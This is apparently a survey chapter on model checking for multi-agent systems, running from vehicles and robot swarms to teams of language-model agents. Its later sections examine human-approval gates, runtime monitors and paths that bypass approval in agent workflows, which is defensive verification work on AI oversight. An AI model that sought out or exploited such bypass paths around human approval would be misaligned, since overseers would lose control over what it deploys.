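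The coin was an assumption about how long vehicles stay in the crossing, and it made the result look precise. When nobody has data on a choice, it is more honest to report the range from best to worst case. If the range is wide, engineers can use it to see which behaviour they need to limit.

A model checker can also use a decision process to compute the agents' strategies. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe mobile robots in offices and care homes whose software used probabilistic model checking to replan their tasks as the map changed. In a sea trial of underwater vehicles that collect data from sensors, strategies computed this way outperformed ones designed by hand. Riley (2022), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints*, applied this to groups of agents that learn by trial and error. A model checker first finds a safe strategy in a simplified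 decision process, and this strategy then restricts what the agents may do while learning. Riley describes the learned behaviour as guaranteed to meet strict safety requirements, but the guarantee depends on the simplified model being accurate. Riley also developed a method for relearning when the model is inaccurate.

### A self-driving vehicle in 2021

In *Hybrid Verification Technique for Decision-Making of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2021), Al-Nuaimi, Wibowo and colleagues checked one vehicle both before and during operation. They built a simulated and a physical version of a small electric vehicle that looks for a space in a car park. It normally drives at 5 miles per hour, slows to 2 when a moving object ahead comes within 6 metres, and stops when the object is within 3 metres.

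At design time they used MCMAS to check the agent's reasoning rules, which connect facts such as "pedestrian detected" to actions such as braking. For every fact b, they required

AG ¬(EX b ∧ EX ¬b),

so that the rules never make the same fact both true and false. They also required each round of reasoning to settle on a stable result. The model had 1,052,670 reachable states, and the check took 0.038 seconds. It shows that the rules do not contradict one another, but it does not show that following them prevents collisions.

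Collisions were the subject of the second check, which PRISM carried out on board. In each reasoning cycle of 100 milliseconds, the agent generated models of its own planned route and of nearby road users. These models combine probabilities with the clocks of timed automata. For example, a pedestrian keeps walking in the same lane with probability 0.6, moves to another lane with probability 0.3 and stops with probability 0.1. Guards and invariants keep each road user at each position for between one and two time units, and the exact moment is an open choice. PRISM then computed

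Pmax=?[F ¬φ],

where φ means that the other road user is at least 1 metre away.

| Other road user | States in the model | Time | Maximum collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | 1,238 | 0.036 s | 0.252 |
| car | 659 | 0.019 s | 0.003 |

Both checks together fit into one reasoning cycle, even on the hardware of the time. The 25 per cent collision probability applies if the vehicle carries on along its planned route regardless. The agent was meant to use the result to choose a safer route, and separate rules would make it stop for a pedestrian at close range.

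The figures are less reliable than the run times. Al-Nuaimi and colleagues say that the speeds and probabilities may not match how people behave. The formula they print for PRISM also counts a violation only if the two x-coordinates differ by at most 1 but are not equal, and likewise for the y-coordinates. It therefore misses a pedestrian directly in front of the vehicle, with the same x-coordinate. If PRISM used the formula as printed, the true maximum in the model could be higher than 0.252. The study covers one worked scenario and does not report how often the probabilities changed the vehicle's decisions, so it mainly shows that checks of this size can run on a moving vehicle.

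### Games between agents

In a decision process, all the open choices work together, either to cause the hazard or to prevent it. In a stochastic game, they belong to agents with different aims. Parker (2023), in *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, describes a logic called rPATL, which adds probabilities to ATL. If g means that vehicle 1 has passed safely,

⟨⟨1⟩⟩Pmax=?[F g]

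is the highest probability of g that vehicle 1 can guarantee, whatever the other agents do. PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, computes it.

The calculation is similar for all of these models. The checker gives the value 1 to states where g holds and 0 to all others. It then repeatedly updates the value of each remaining state s, using the values x_t of the possible next states t and the probability P(s, a, t) of moving from s to t under action a.

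| Model | New value of state s |
|---|---|
| Markov chain | the sum of P(s, t) · x_t over all t |
| decision process | the largest such sum over all actions a, or the smallest for the minimum |
| game in which agents take turns | the largest sum if vehicle 1 chooses in s, the smallest if an opponent chooses |
| game with simultaneous moves | the value of a small one-step game over all pairs of actions |

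The probability of avoiding a hazard that an agent can guarantee may depend on whether agents take turns. In the earlier example of two vehicles meeting on a narrow road, assume that they collide if both swerve to the same side of the road. If they take turns and vehicle 1 chooses first, a hostile vehicle 2 can always hit it, so the value, meaning the highest probability of avoiding a collision that vehicle 1 can guarantee, is 0. If vehicle 1 chooses second, the value is 1. If they choose simultaneously, the value is 0.5, which vehicle 1 achieves by picking a side at random with equal probability, whereas any strategy without randomness guarantees only 0.

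Real drivers are rarely hostile, and here both want to avoid a crash. PRISM-games can instead look for Nash equilibria and choose one with the highest total payoff for all agents. On the narrow road, the vehicles always avoid each other if both know who takes which side. But two equilibria achieve this, one for each way of assigning the sides, so vehicles that compute their strategies separately may choose different ones and collide. Parker describes equilibria in which a public signal coordinates the agents, as a traffic light does.

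Analysis with stochastic games also revealed problems in a published protocol for sharing energy between households when some participants behaved selfishly. An analysis that assumed everyone would follow the protocol could not have revealed them. A simple incentive scheme reduced the problems. The method has important gaps, and Parker notes that little work exists on stochastic games in which agents see only part of the state, as robots usually do.

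### Two robots and an error of one percentage point

All these calculations need exact probabilities, which nobody has for a real robot. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) replaces each probability with an interval and adds an extra player, called nature, that picks the worst values within the intervals. The researchers added this method to PRISM-games and tested it on existing benchmarks, letting each uncertain probability be slightly higher or lower.

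In one benchmark, two robots move at the same time towards separate goals. The tool computes, for each robot, the probability of reaching its goal within a step limit without a collision, and adds the two. The best possible value is therefore 2. With an allowance of 0.01 in either direction, the results were:

| Size and step limit | States | Value with exact probabilities | Value in the worst case | Time, exact | Time, worst case |
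|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 226 | 1.55 | 1.50 | 0.26 s | 0.60 s |
| 8 | 3,970 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.03 s | 54.74 s |
| 12 | 20,450 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 8.55 s | 2,895.60 s |

In the largest model, an error of one percentage point in each probability lowers the result by almost a fifth, because small errors accumulate over longer paths. A late arrival also counts as a failure, so the low values do not necessarily mean frequent collisions. In a variant of the smallest model, where one robot had a limit of eight steps and the other had none, the value was 2.00 even in the worst case.

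Both values rest on the assumption that the robots follow the equilibrium the tool found. This assumption is stronger when the probabilities are uncertain, because strategies that are in equilibrium for one set of probabilities may not be in equilibrium for another. He and Parker therefore accept only strategies that remain in equilibrium for every set of probabilities within the intervals, and some games have no such strategies.

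The worst-case calculation for the largest model took 48 minutes, more than 300 times as long as the exact one. If the agents have directly opposed aims, the calculation can treat nature as part of the opponent, which adds much less time. In those tests the running time at most roughly doubled, even for models with more than two million states. For both kinds of game, the running time seemed to depend more on how many actions each agent could choose from than on the number of states.

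## Why the number of states grows and how it is kept down

Two vehicles with four local states each have only 16 global states, so a search can easily visit them all. Each extra vehicle multiplies the total by four, so n vehicles have 4ⁿ global states. Ten vehicles have 1,048,576 and twenty have about 1.1 × 10¹². Computer scientists call this growth "state explosion". At 40 bits per state, listing the states of twenty vehicles would take about 5.5 terabytes.

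The rules make some states unreachable, but this doesn't stop the growth. In the repaired crossing, where a vehicle checks and enters in one move, twenty vehicles have 3²⁰ global states, about 3.5 billion. At most one vehicle can be inside at a time, so the system can reach only about 11.5 million of those states. That number still more than doubles with each added vehicle.

State explosion is separate from the computation that the formula adds, which is usually small because most formulas are short. It is also separate from undecidability, which affects some ATL questions even though each model is finite. Kim, Jamroga and colleagues (2025) note in *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* that checking systems described agent by agent ranges from PSPACE-complete to undecidable. PSPACE-complete problems need only a moderate amount of memory in theory,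 but every known algorithm for them can take exponential time.

The remedies below reduce the number of states a tool has to store or visit. Some lead to the same verdict as the full search. With others, either a pass or a failure can be trusted, but not both.

### Describing sets instead of listing states

Symbolic model checking stores a description of a set of states instead of storing each state separately. One such description is a binary decision diagram (BDD), a chart of yes-or-no questions about the bits of a state. The questions follow a fixed order, and identical parts of the chart are stored only once.

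For example, a chart can describe the set of states in which at least one of twenty vehicles is crossing, where the code for "crossing" is 11. The chart first tests vehicle 1's two bits. If both are 1, the state is in the set. Otherwise, the chart tests vehicle 2's bits, and so on. Forty tests, two per vehicle, are therefore enough to describe about 1.1 × 10¹² states. The backward search works as before, except that each round computes the predecessors of a whole set at once. This allowed tools to handle the air traffic models with 10¹⁰⁷ states.

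The encoding loses no information, so every formula keeps its truth value. But the chart can be large, and its size may depend on the order of the questions. For example, a chart might represent the states in which vehicle 1 has the same position as vehicle 11, vehicle 2 the same as vehicle 12, and so on. It needs 60 questions if those about each pair are placed together, but more than a million if those about vehicles 1 to 10 come first, because it then has to keep all 4¹⁰ combinations of their positions apart. A tool that runs out of memory gives no verdict, so the main danger is that the engineer then simplifies the model too much.

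### Skipping orders and mirror images

Many paths differ only in the order of moves that don't affect each other. If ten vehicles each move from "away" to "waiting", they can do so in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, which together pass through 1,024 states. No vehicle's rule depends on whether another is waiting, so all the orders have the same result. Partial-order reduction explores just one of them, which passes through 11 states.

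The reduction preserves LTL formulas without the operator X, provided that the skipped differences don't affect any fact in the formula. For example, a tool that used the reduction above to check whether vehicle 2 can start waiting before vehicle 1 might miss the relevant path. The tool must also avoid postponing a move forever. If it always explored vehicle 1's moves first, it could follow vehicle 1 round its four positions, return to a state it had already visited and stop without ever moving vehicle 2. Tools therefore require that any move possible somewhere in a loop is explored from at least one state in that loop.

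Symmetry reduction relies on identical agents being interchangeable. The states (waiting, crossing) and (crossing, waiting) are equivalent with respect to the hazard, so the checker needs only one of them. If the vehicles are identical, the checker only needs to record how many are in each position. *Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols is Easy* (2020) calls such a list of numbers a configuration. For n vehicles and four positions, there are (n + 3)(n + 2)(n + 1)/6 configurations.

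| Vehicles | Global states | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 286 |
| 20 | about 1.1 × 10¹² | 1,771 |

Counting gives the right answer to any question that treats all vehicles alike, such as whether two of them can be in the crossing together, but it cannot show whether a particular vehicle waits forever. In the repaired crossing, the configurations "one waiting, one away", "two waiting" and "one waiting, one crossing" can repeat endlessly. The counts are the same whether the vehicles take turns or the same one always waits.

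### Abstraction and refinement

Abstraction merges states even when they are not equivalent. Suppose each of two vehicles also stores one of five destinations, which gives 20² = 400 global states. The vehicles follow the safe rule that a waiting vehicle becomes cleared only if the other is neither cleared nor crossing. An engineer drops the destinations and merges "waiting" and "cleared" into one position, "near", which leaves nine states. The abstract model includes a move if any of the merged states allows it.

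This is an over-approximation, because it allows every path of the original and some extra ones. The checker now reports the hazard:

(away, away) → (near, away) → (crossing, away) → (crossing, near) → (crossing, crossing).

The tool replays the path in the original model to check whether this hazard is real. Vehicle 2 arrives at "near" as a waiting vehicle. It must be cleared before it can enter the crossing, and the rule forbids this while vehicle 1 is inside, so the hazard is false. The tool then splits "near" back into "waiting" and "cleared" and checks again. This time the hazard is unreachable. The tool never had to add the destinations back, so the proof needed 16 states instead of 400.

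This loop is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. It ends when the abstract model has no hazardous path or when the replay shows that a hazardous path also exists in the original model. If the original model is finite, the loop must end, but the refined model may by then be nearly as large as the original.

An under-approximation leaves out some of the system's paths. For instance, an engineer might assume that each vehicle completes its round before the other moves. Any hazard found in such a model is real, but this model omits the collision in the original crossing, which can happen only when both vehicles are cleared at the same time.

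| Result for "the hazard never occurs" | Over-approximation | Under-approximation |
|---|---|---|
| holds | also holds in the original | shows nothing about the missing paths |
| fails | may be a false alarm, so replay the path | fails in the original too |

The reverse holds for formulas about what the system can do. If an over-approximation satisfies EF crossing₁, the path into the crossing may be one that the approximation added, so the real vehicle might never get across.

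### Removing variables from a voting model

Kim and colleagues tested abstraction on a simplified model of Estonian elections, in which voters can vote by post, over the internet or on paper. The model has one agent for each voter, one for the election authority and one for a coercer who punishes voters for disobeying. Clocks limit when each method is available. One formula states that a voter can avoid punishment only by abstaining. A true result is bad here, because it means the coercer can force people to abstain.

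One method removes chosen variables from each agent's model before generating the global states. For each location in the model, it first estimates which values a variable could have there. This estimate doesn't take the clocks into account, although they stay in the model, so it may include some impossible values but leaves out no possible ones. The method then replaces each move that depended on the variable with one version for each estimated value.

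The researchers tried three abstractions, each removing more than the one before. The first removed the authority's vote counts, the second also removed each voter's choice of voting method, and the third also removed the record of votes and punishments for all voters except one. Uppaal then checked the models on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory. With three candidates and no second vote allowed, the results for forced abstention were:

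| Voters | Original model | Second abstraction | Third abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 million states, 3 s | 47,000 states, under 1 s | 22,000 states, under 1 s |
| 4 | 79 million states, 369 s | 1.3 million states, 6 s | 400,000 states, 5 s |
| 5 | out of memory | 35 million states, 208 s | 7.1 million states, 118 s |
| 6 | out of memory | out of memory | 120 million states, 2,542 s |

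For four voters, the third abstraction reduced the number of states by a factor of about 200 and the time by a factor of about 70. Each added voter multiplied the number of states by about 17 or 18, compared with nearly 80 in the original model. Growth was slower but still exponential, so the abstraction made it possible to check models with only two or three more voters. Models with seven voters could be checked only if there was a single candidate.

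The first abstraction left the number of states unchanged in every row, and the times differed from the original's by only a few seconds. This is probably because the votes stored elsewhere in the model already determine the counts. Kim and colleagues say that removing a variable helps most when it is largely independent of the remaining variables. The formula should not depend on it either. They see no easy way to select such variables automatically and recommend asking an expert on the system.

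Abstraction was also unnecessary when the formula about abstention was false. In the version of the model where people could vote again, the checker found a counterexample in less than a second every time. When proving the other formula, about forced participation, in that version, the checker still ran out of memory at four voters without abstraction and at six voters and two candidates with it.

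The correctness proof covers timed formulas about all paths, which suits safety properties. It does not cover formulas about what some path makes possible.

### Checking one agent at a time

Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids building the global model. The engineer checks each agent separately under assumptions about the others, then shows that the others satisfy those assumptions.

For example, a signal box might give vehicles permission to enter the crossing. One check shows that a vehicle enters only with permission and reports leaving only after it has left. A second check shows that, if such reports are true, the box never gives a new permission before the previous vehicle has reported leaving. Together these results imply that two vehicles are never inside at once. If all the vehicles run the same program, the first check covers every one of them, and its size does not depend on how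 many there are. The platoon study divided its problem in a similar way.

The conclusion is reliable only if the assumptions are true. If a vehicle can report leaving while its trailer is still on the crossing, both checks may be correct and the conclusion false. Assumptions that are too weak cause false alarms instead, because a box that must allow for any report at any time can guarantee almost nothing.

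Circular assumptions can fail to prove that something eventually happens. Suppose vehicle 1 guarantees that it will eventually cross if vehicle 2 does, and vehicle 2 guarantees that it will eventually cross if vehicle 1 does. Both guarantees hold if the vehicles wait for each other forever, so they don't show that either vehicle crosses. For safety properties, circular reasoning can work if each agent's guarantee depends only on the past. If both vehicles obey a rule at the start, and each obeys it at the next step as long as the other has obeyed it so far, then neither can be the first to break it.

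### Any number of identical agents

Every method so far checks a system with a fixed number of agents. Parameterised verification checks whether a property holds for every number of agents. A typical question, from *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is whether two agents can ever be in a restricted area when the number of agents is unknown. This is difficult because there are infinitely many systems to analyse, as *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (2026) points out.

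Sometimes checking a small system is enough to answer the question for all larger ones, and a simple argument of this kind applies to the crossing. Suppose n identical vehicles use the crossing, and a waiting vehicle may become cleared if no other vehicle is crossing.

1. Take any path on which two of the n vehicles end up in the crossing together.
2. Delete all the moves of the other vehicles.
3. The remaining moves are still legal, because under this rule another vehicle can block a move but never make one possible.
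4. The result is a hazardous path for two vehicles.

Conversely, any hazardous path for two vehicles is also possible with n vehicles, because the others can stay away. Checking two vehicles therefore answers the question for every larger number. Researchers call the smaller number, here two, a cutoff.

A cutoff has to be proved. Suppose a barrier opens only when three vehicles are waiting and then lets them all in. With two vehicles, neither ever enters, so the model is safe, but with three, they collide. Step 3 fails here because the other two vehicles can enter only when the third is waiting too.

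No general method solves all such problems. *Antichains for Concurrent Parameterized Games* (2026) credits Apt and Kozen with the first proof that parameterised verification is undecidable, and adds that even simple properties are often undecidable when agents have identities. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues, 2017) shows that, for robots on a ring of unknown size, safety is decidable if the robots move in step. If they move asynchronously, safety is undecidable in general but decidable for one class of algorithms.

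### A swarm that loses a robot

Robot swarms suit these methods well because a swarm consists of many simple robots running the same program. The alpha algorithm is meant to keep such a swarm together using only short-range radio. A robot drives forward while it has at least α neighbours in range. If it has fewer, it turns round and drives back, and once it has rejoined the swarm it turns left or right at random. Winfield, Sa and colleagues specified the algorithm and its goals in temporal logic in *Using Temporal Logic to Specify Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems* (2005), as work in progress towards a proof.

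In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues later used the model checker NuSMV to test whether every robot is connected infinitely often (G F connected). Their robots move on a square grid whose opposite edges join. On a 5 × 5 grid, a robot has 25 positions, four directions and two modes, or 200 combinations. That makes up to 40,000 states for two robots and 8 million for three. With all robots moving simultaneously, checking took less than a second for two robots and less than an hour for three. On a 6 × 6 grid, checking three robots took more than an hour.

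The property held for two robots but failed for three. In one counterexample, two robots drive north, one behind the other, while the third heads south, loses contact and turns round. It then follows the others at the same speed and never catches up. The same behaviour appeared in a separate simulation, and Dixon and colleagues identify it as a known flaw in the algorithm.

When robots moved one at a time, even two robots failed. Dixon and colleagues judged the failing paths unrealistic because one robot could take many steps before the other reacted, but the real robots behave almost as if synchronised. They describe a manual version of the refinement loop, in which a person examines each failing path and decides whether to correct the algorithm or the model.

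A swarm may need more than three robots to work, so Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, looked for a result that covers every size. They model a few robots individually and combine all the others into one abstract agent, which records which local states contain at least one robot, but not how many. When a robot leaves a local state, the abstract agent allows both that others remain there and that it was the last. The resulting model is an over-approximation, so a formula that holds in it holds for every larger swarm, but a formula that fails in it may still hold for those swarms.

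The formula failed for the alpha algorithm in this abstraction, so their tool searched for a cutoff. The tool compares the abstract model with a concrete swarm of c robots. The number c is a cutoff if the concrete swarm can reproduce the relevant behaviour of the abstract model and additional robots cannot block any step that all robots must take together. The search took about nine minutes and found a cutoff of three. Checking three robots took another 15 seconds and showed that the formula fails, so it fails for every swarm of three or more robots on that 5 × 5 grid.

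Checking larger swarms directly took 197 seconds for five robots and timed out for seven. The paper reports 2.76 × 10³⁴ states for five robots, which looks doubtful next to 177,243 for three, so the running times are a better guide to how fast the number of states grows.

A large swarm can fail because all the robots start in the same square, and all but one can drive east while the last drives west. This depends on the model having no collision avoidance, so that any number of robots can share a square. If each square held only one robot, as in the model by Dixon and colleagues, 25 robots would fill the grid and none could lose contact. The result for "every size" therefore applies to robots that can overlap on a small grid.

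According to *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), an earlier paper by the same researchers, a cutoff need not exist, so the search for one may also never end. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio present a procedure for properties that appear only once a swarm is large enough. They describe it as sound and complete, and apply it to a related algorithm called beta.

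### Groups with and without a controller

The number of agents can also change while the system runs, and some agents may be uncontrollable. *Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems* (De Masellis and Goranko, 2019) extends ATL to such systems. Formulas in the extended logic can express that n controllable agents can ensure a goal against at most m uncontrollable ones, where n and m can be fixed numbers or variables.

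One example is a fortress with three entrances, which falls only if the defenders lose all three on the same night. Whether an entrance is lost depends on two thresholds. An entrance with fewer defenders than the lower threshold is lost, and one with at least as many as the higher threshold holds against any attack. Between the two, it is lost if the attackers there outnumber the defenders. Suppose the thresholds are two and five. Five defenders can then hold the fortress against any number of attackers by all guarding one entrance. Four defenders can hold it against at most five attackers, by placing two at each of two entrances, because the attackers would need three at each to take both.

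The model has two states, "held" and "captured", and the next state depends only on how many agents choose each action, not on which ones. De Masellis and Goranko write these conditions in Presburger arithmetic, which covers whole numbers, addition and comparison. An algorithm can decide whether any statement in this arithmetic is true, including statements about every possible number of attackers. The method therefore works for any number of attackers without a cutoff, provided that the model has finitely many states.

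In return, it requires that all agents have the same available actions in each state, and that an action have the same effect whoever performs it. Agents may differ only in whether the controller directs them. Votes in a secret ballot fit this description, as do requests to a server that treats all its users alike, but an ambulance with priority at the crossing does not.

The swarm proofs also require identical agents, which is a problem when equipment breaks. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, cites a study of the alpha algorithm in which a robot's partial failure caused more trouble than its total failure. A robot with a working radio and a broken motor no longer follows the common program. A proof for any number of healthy robots covers it only if the modeller has included that fault in the possible behaviour of every robot.

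## Checking teams of language-model agents

A proof about a swarm can cover any number of robots because they all run the same written program. A language model has no written rules listing what it may do in each state. Its next output depends on its numerical weights and the whole conversation so far, and a model checker can search neither. The checker can search the surrounding program, which determines what each of the language model's outputs can cause.

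### The output as an open choice

Suppose a language-model agent called the writer drafts changes to a website, another called the reviewer approves each change or asks for a revision, and an ordinary program puts approved changes online. An engineer can model this system as follows.

| Part of the system | In the model |
|---|---|
| workflow | which step may follow which |
| tools | calls that may succeed or fail |
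| permissions | which agent may call which tool |
| messages | queues that carry a fixed list of labels, such as "approve" and "revise" |
| locks | which agent, if any, holds each shared resource |
| language model | at each decision, a free choice among all the options that the surrounding program accepts |

The reviewer can write any text, but the surrounding program classifies it as an approval, a request for revision, or neither. The reviewer therefore has three moves, and the checker explores all of them each time, even if a particular language model would almost never make one of them.

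Leaving the choice open also keeps the model small, because an agent that may choose any option on the list at any point does not need to record the conversation in its local state. The result remains valid if the developer replaces the language model, provided the list of options is still complete.

According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentVerify, a 2026 preprint, treats the language model as a nondeterministic component of a finite-state machine and checks separate LTL formulas for memory, tool calls, skills and the points where a person must give approval. They rate the study at high risk of bias.

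For a single change to the website, the formula

¬deploy W approve

means that the change does not go online before the reviewer has approved it. Whether this holds depends on the deployment program, not on what the reviewer writes, so a model checker can settle it.

The check can't determine whether the reviewer was right to approve. If the engineer adds a fact "faulty" to the formal model, EF(deploy ∧ faulty) is true, because a reviewer with a free choice may approve anything. The same is true of every hazard that only the language model's judgement prevents. The formal model is useful for finding which hazards remain unreachable even when the language model gives the worst possible answer. For example, the hazard becomes unreachable if the deployment program also runs a test that detects every fault, but someone then has to justify the assumption that the test does detect every fault.

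The list of options must also cover every effect an output can have. A tool that runs any command the agent types could change files, permissions or the deployment program itself. A model that treats this tool as a harmless "run command" step omits those effects. Allowing the tool to change anything makes almost every hazard reachable, so the engineer learns more by restricting what the tool can do before modelling it.

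Liveness properties are difficult for a different reason. The reviewer may ask for revisions forever, so the property "every change eventually goes online" fails. A fairness assumption that the reviewer eventually approves would remove this counterexample, but it would depend on the language model's judgement. The designer can instead change the system by limiting the number of revisions and then handing the decision to a person.

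### Thirty properties for a host agent and its sub-tasks

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) proposes a general model for teams of agents that combine two communication standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools, and Agent-to-Agent (A2A) lets agents delegate tasks to one another. In the paper's example, a user asks a financial-planning system to create a budget and invest $1,000. One agent gathers market data, another calculates the risk and a third makes the investment.

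The first part of the framework describes the host agent, which deals with the user. Its language model works out what the user wants, looks up suitable agents and tools in a registry, and draws up a graph showing which sub-tasks must finish before others can start. An orchestrator then sends the sub-tasks through a communication layer and combines the results.

The second part describes the life cycle of a sub-task, which has eleven possible states. A sub-task is created, waits for any others it depends on, becomes ready, is sent to an agent or tool, runs and completes. If it fails, the host may schedule a retry, select a fallback or end it with a permanent error. The user or an outside agent can also cancel it.

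The paper lists 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for the sub-task:

| Kind of property | Host agent | Sub-task |
|---|---|---|
| liveness | 6 | 6 |
| safety | 5 | 5 |
| completeness | 1 | none |
| fairness | 2 | none |
| reachability | 2 | none |
| limits on the next state | none | 3 |

One of the safety properties is

AG(invoke(e) → validated(e)),

where e is an outside agent or tool. The host never calls e unless e has passed the system's validation. A finite path that ends with a call to an unvalidated tool would refute it. The formula relies on a validation module, which the paper assumes to be correct. It also leaves open how recent the validation must be, so a tool that has changed since it passed could repeat the problem of the stale clearance at the crossing.

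One of the liveness properties is

AG(request → AF reply),

so every request from a user eventually gets a reply. Only an infinite path can refute this. For instance, a sub-task might run, fail, wait for a retry, run again and fail again without end. This path is a lasso, and a limit on the number of retries would exclude it.

Allegrini and colleagues define these properties but do not report running a model checker. They leave for future work the task of deriving models from real code and checking them for violations. Until someone does this, the framework is only a specification, and nobody knows how many existing systems satisfy it.

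Some of the formulas would also need changes first. One property is that it is "always possible" for the system to reach a reply, but its formula, EF reply, only requires that a reply be possible from the starting state. AG EF reply would match the description, because it requires that a reply be possible from every reachable state. Another formula requires a failed sub-task without a fallback to move to a retry, a permanent error or cancellation at the next step. This works for a single sub-task, but when several take turns to move, the next step may belong to another sub-task, and the formula fails although nothing is wrong.

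The list also seems not to cover a hazard described in the paper's introduction, in which an agent without access to a sensitive tool asks an agent with access to use it on its behalf. Both agents may have passed validation, in which case the safety formula above holds. To exclude this case, the model would have to record the originator of each request, and another formula would have to require that the originator have permission to use the tool.

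### Workflows as graphs

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) does derive models from code, but for a narrower class of systems. Developers often use a framework such as LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google's Agent Development Kit to fix in advance which step of a workflow may follow which. Agentproof extracts this structure from the framework as a graph. Each node has a type, for example a language-model call, a tool, a router that chooses a branch, or a person.

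The tool runs six checks on the graph:

- the workflow can reach every exit
- every step it can reach still leads to some exit
- no step other than an exit is a dead end
- every branch from a router has a condition
- every tool step names its tools
- the workflow includes a person, if the user requires one.

In an email example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary messages but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. Urgent messages still go out, but ordinary ones stop silently at the draft. Agentproof reports the path from the start to the dead end. A test would reveal the fault only if it included an ordinary message.

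Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows with 5 to 12 nodes each. Five had structural defects and ten had no step for human approval (27 and 55 per cent, according to the paper's abstract). These figures do not show how common such faults are in practice, because the researchers wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included known mistakes.

The second figure is even less reliable. For this check, the paper reports one false positive and a precision of 0.75, excluding debatable cases. This implies that only three of the ten findings were clear violations and that six were debatable, because a low-risk workflow may not need a person's approval. The basic check also tests only whether the graph includes a person anywhere. A stricter version removes all human steps and tests whether the workflow can still reach a sensitive tool. If it can, some path bypasses the approval.

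Users can also write rules about the order of events. Agentproof translates each rule into a small automaton and searches it together with the graph, much as an LTL checker does. The researchers wrote 15 rules and compared this search with ten random runs of each workflow. The search found every violation that the random runs found and one more, a missing human review after an email draft.

The rules themselves need the same care as any other formula. One is meant to ensure that a person approves a deployment, and the paper prints it as

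deploy → F approve.

This allows the deployment to come first. Under the paper's definition of the arrow, a violation also requires a second deployment before any approval, so a workflow that deploys once without ever asking for approval passes. The intended rule is ¬deploy W approve, which the rule language can't express directly because it does not allow "not" inside "until". The stricter human-approval check would catch this case.

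The structural checks are fast enough, taking about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes. The accuracy of the extracted graph is a greater concern. All 27 extraction tests used simplified stand-ins for real programs. For LangGraph, the tool recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it misses an approval step called "manager_sign_off" and would presumably accept a language-model step called "humanise_text" as human. The search also follows branches that a router may never take, which can cause false alarms.

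Agentproof's main limitation for teams of agents is that it examines one sequence of steps at a time, even where a workflow starts several branches in parallel. It does not explore the orders in which parallel agents can act, so it can't find a deadlock in which two agents each wait for the other.

### Repairing a protocol from its counterexamples

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, address this gap. They presented their system at a conference in May 2026. It uses a language model to design the rules by which a team coordinates, and a model checker to find the mistakes:

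1. From a task description in ordinary English, Claude Opus 4.6 lists the agents, the locks and counters they share, and the message channels between them, with the labels that each channel may carry.
2. It writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a notation close to ordinary program code. Wherever an agent has to make a decision, the code has an "either … or" that leaves the choice open.
3. A translator turns the PlusCal into TLA+, and the model checker TLC searches all orders of steps and all choices.
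4. If TLC finds a violation, the language model receives the counterexample and edits the steps. Then TLC runs again.
5. Once TLC finds nothing more, each agent gets its verified steps as part of its prompt. During the run, a monitor rejects any use of a lock, channel or label that is not on the list.

TLC checks that no two agents hold the same lock, that the team never deadlocks, and that no agent finishes while still holding a lock. It also checks that no messages remain unread when all agents have finished. By default, each channel can hold three messages. TLC treats a path that would exceed this limit as a violation instead of silently dropping it.

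The researchers wrote 48 tasks, in 16 families with an easy, a medium and a hard version each. The tasks involve three to seven agents and include shared software projects, hospital consultations and semiconductor production. The first design passed in 30 tasks, including 14 of the 16 easy ones but only 4 of the 16 hard ones. The other 18 tasks passed after one to four repairs.

All nine tasks that involved only locks passed on the first attempt, including one with seven dining philosophers, a classic exercise in which neighbours share forks. The usual solution is for everyone to take locks in the same fixed order, which the language model could already supply. The other tasks also needed messages, and all 29 repair attempts were on these tasks. Of those attempts, 20 dealt with deadlocks, 5 with searches that took too long, 3 with syntax errors and 1 with unread messages.

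### A 97-step deadlock

In the task with the largest model, a team of agents writes a long survey paper. Four researchers each write a section, a data analyst supplies figures, a reviewer accepts sections or sends them back, and an editor assembles the paper. The agents share 6 locks and 17 channels.

In the first design, the data analyst answers one request from each researcher and then stops. TLC returned a path of 97 steps that ends in a deadlock. On this path, the analyst has served all four researchers and finished. The reviewer then sends researcher D's section back. D begins its revision and asks the analyst for new figures, as its instructions require, but nobody is left to read the request. The others soon get stuck too:

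| Agent | Waits for |
|---|---|
| researcher D | figures from the analyst, which has finished |
| reviewer | D's revised section |
| editor | the reviewer's approval of that section |

Every agent follows its own steps correctly. The analyst's rule is wrong only because another agent may reject a section after the analyst has stopped counting. A test in which the reviewer accepted D's first version would not have revealed the error.

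The first repair let the analyst accept requests from any researcher in any order and made it stop only after every researcher had reported being done. The reviewer had a similar flaw, because it counted approvals and could also stop too early. The second repair added a message for researchers to tell the reviewer they were done, and gave the reviewer a record of which ones were. TLC then searched 7.7 million states and found no violation.

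Six of the 20 deadlock repairs were for a central agent that stopped too early. Another seven were for an agent that chose which agent to wait for before any message had arrived. It could then wait forever for one agent while a message from another went unread. These repairs let it respond to whichever message arrived first.

The result for the survey paper does not show that the reviewer's verdicts are sound or that the paper ever gets finished. The reviewer may reject sections forever. Xia and colleagues deliberately leave out liveness properties because endless rejection can be legitimate behaviour in such a team.

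### Where the proof and the running team differ

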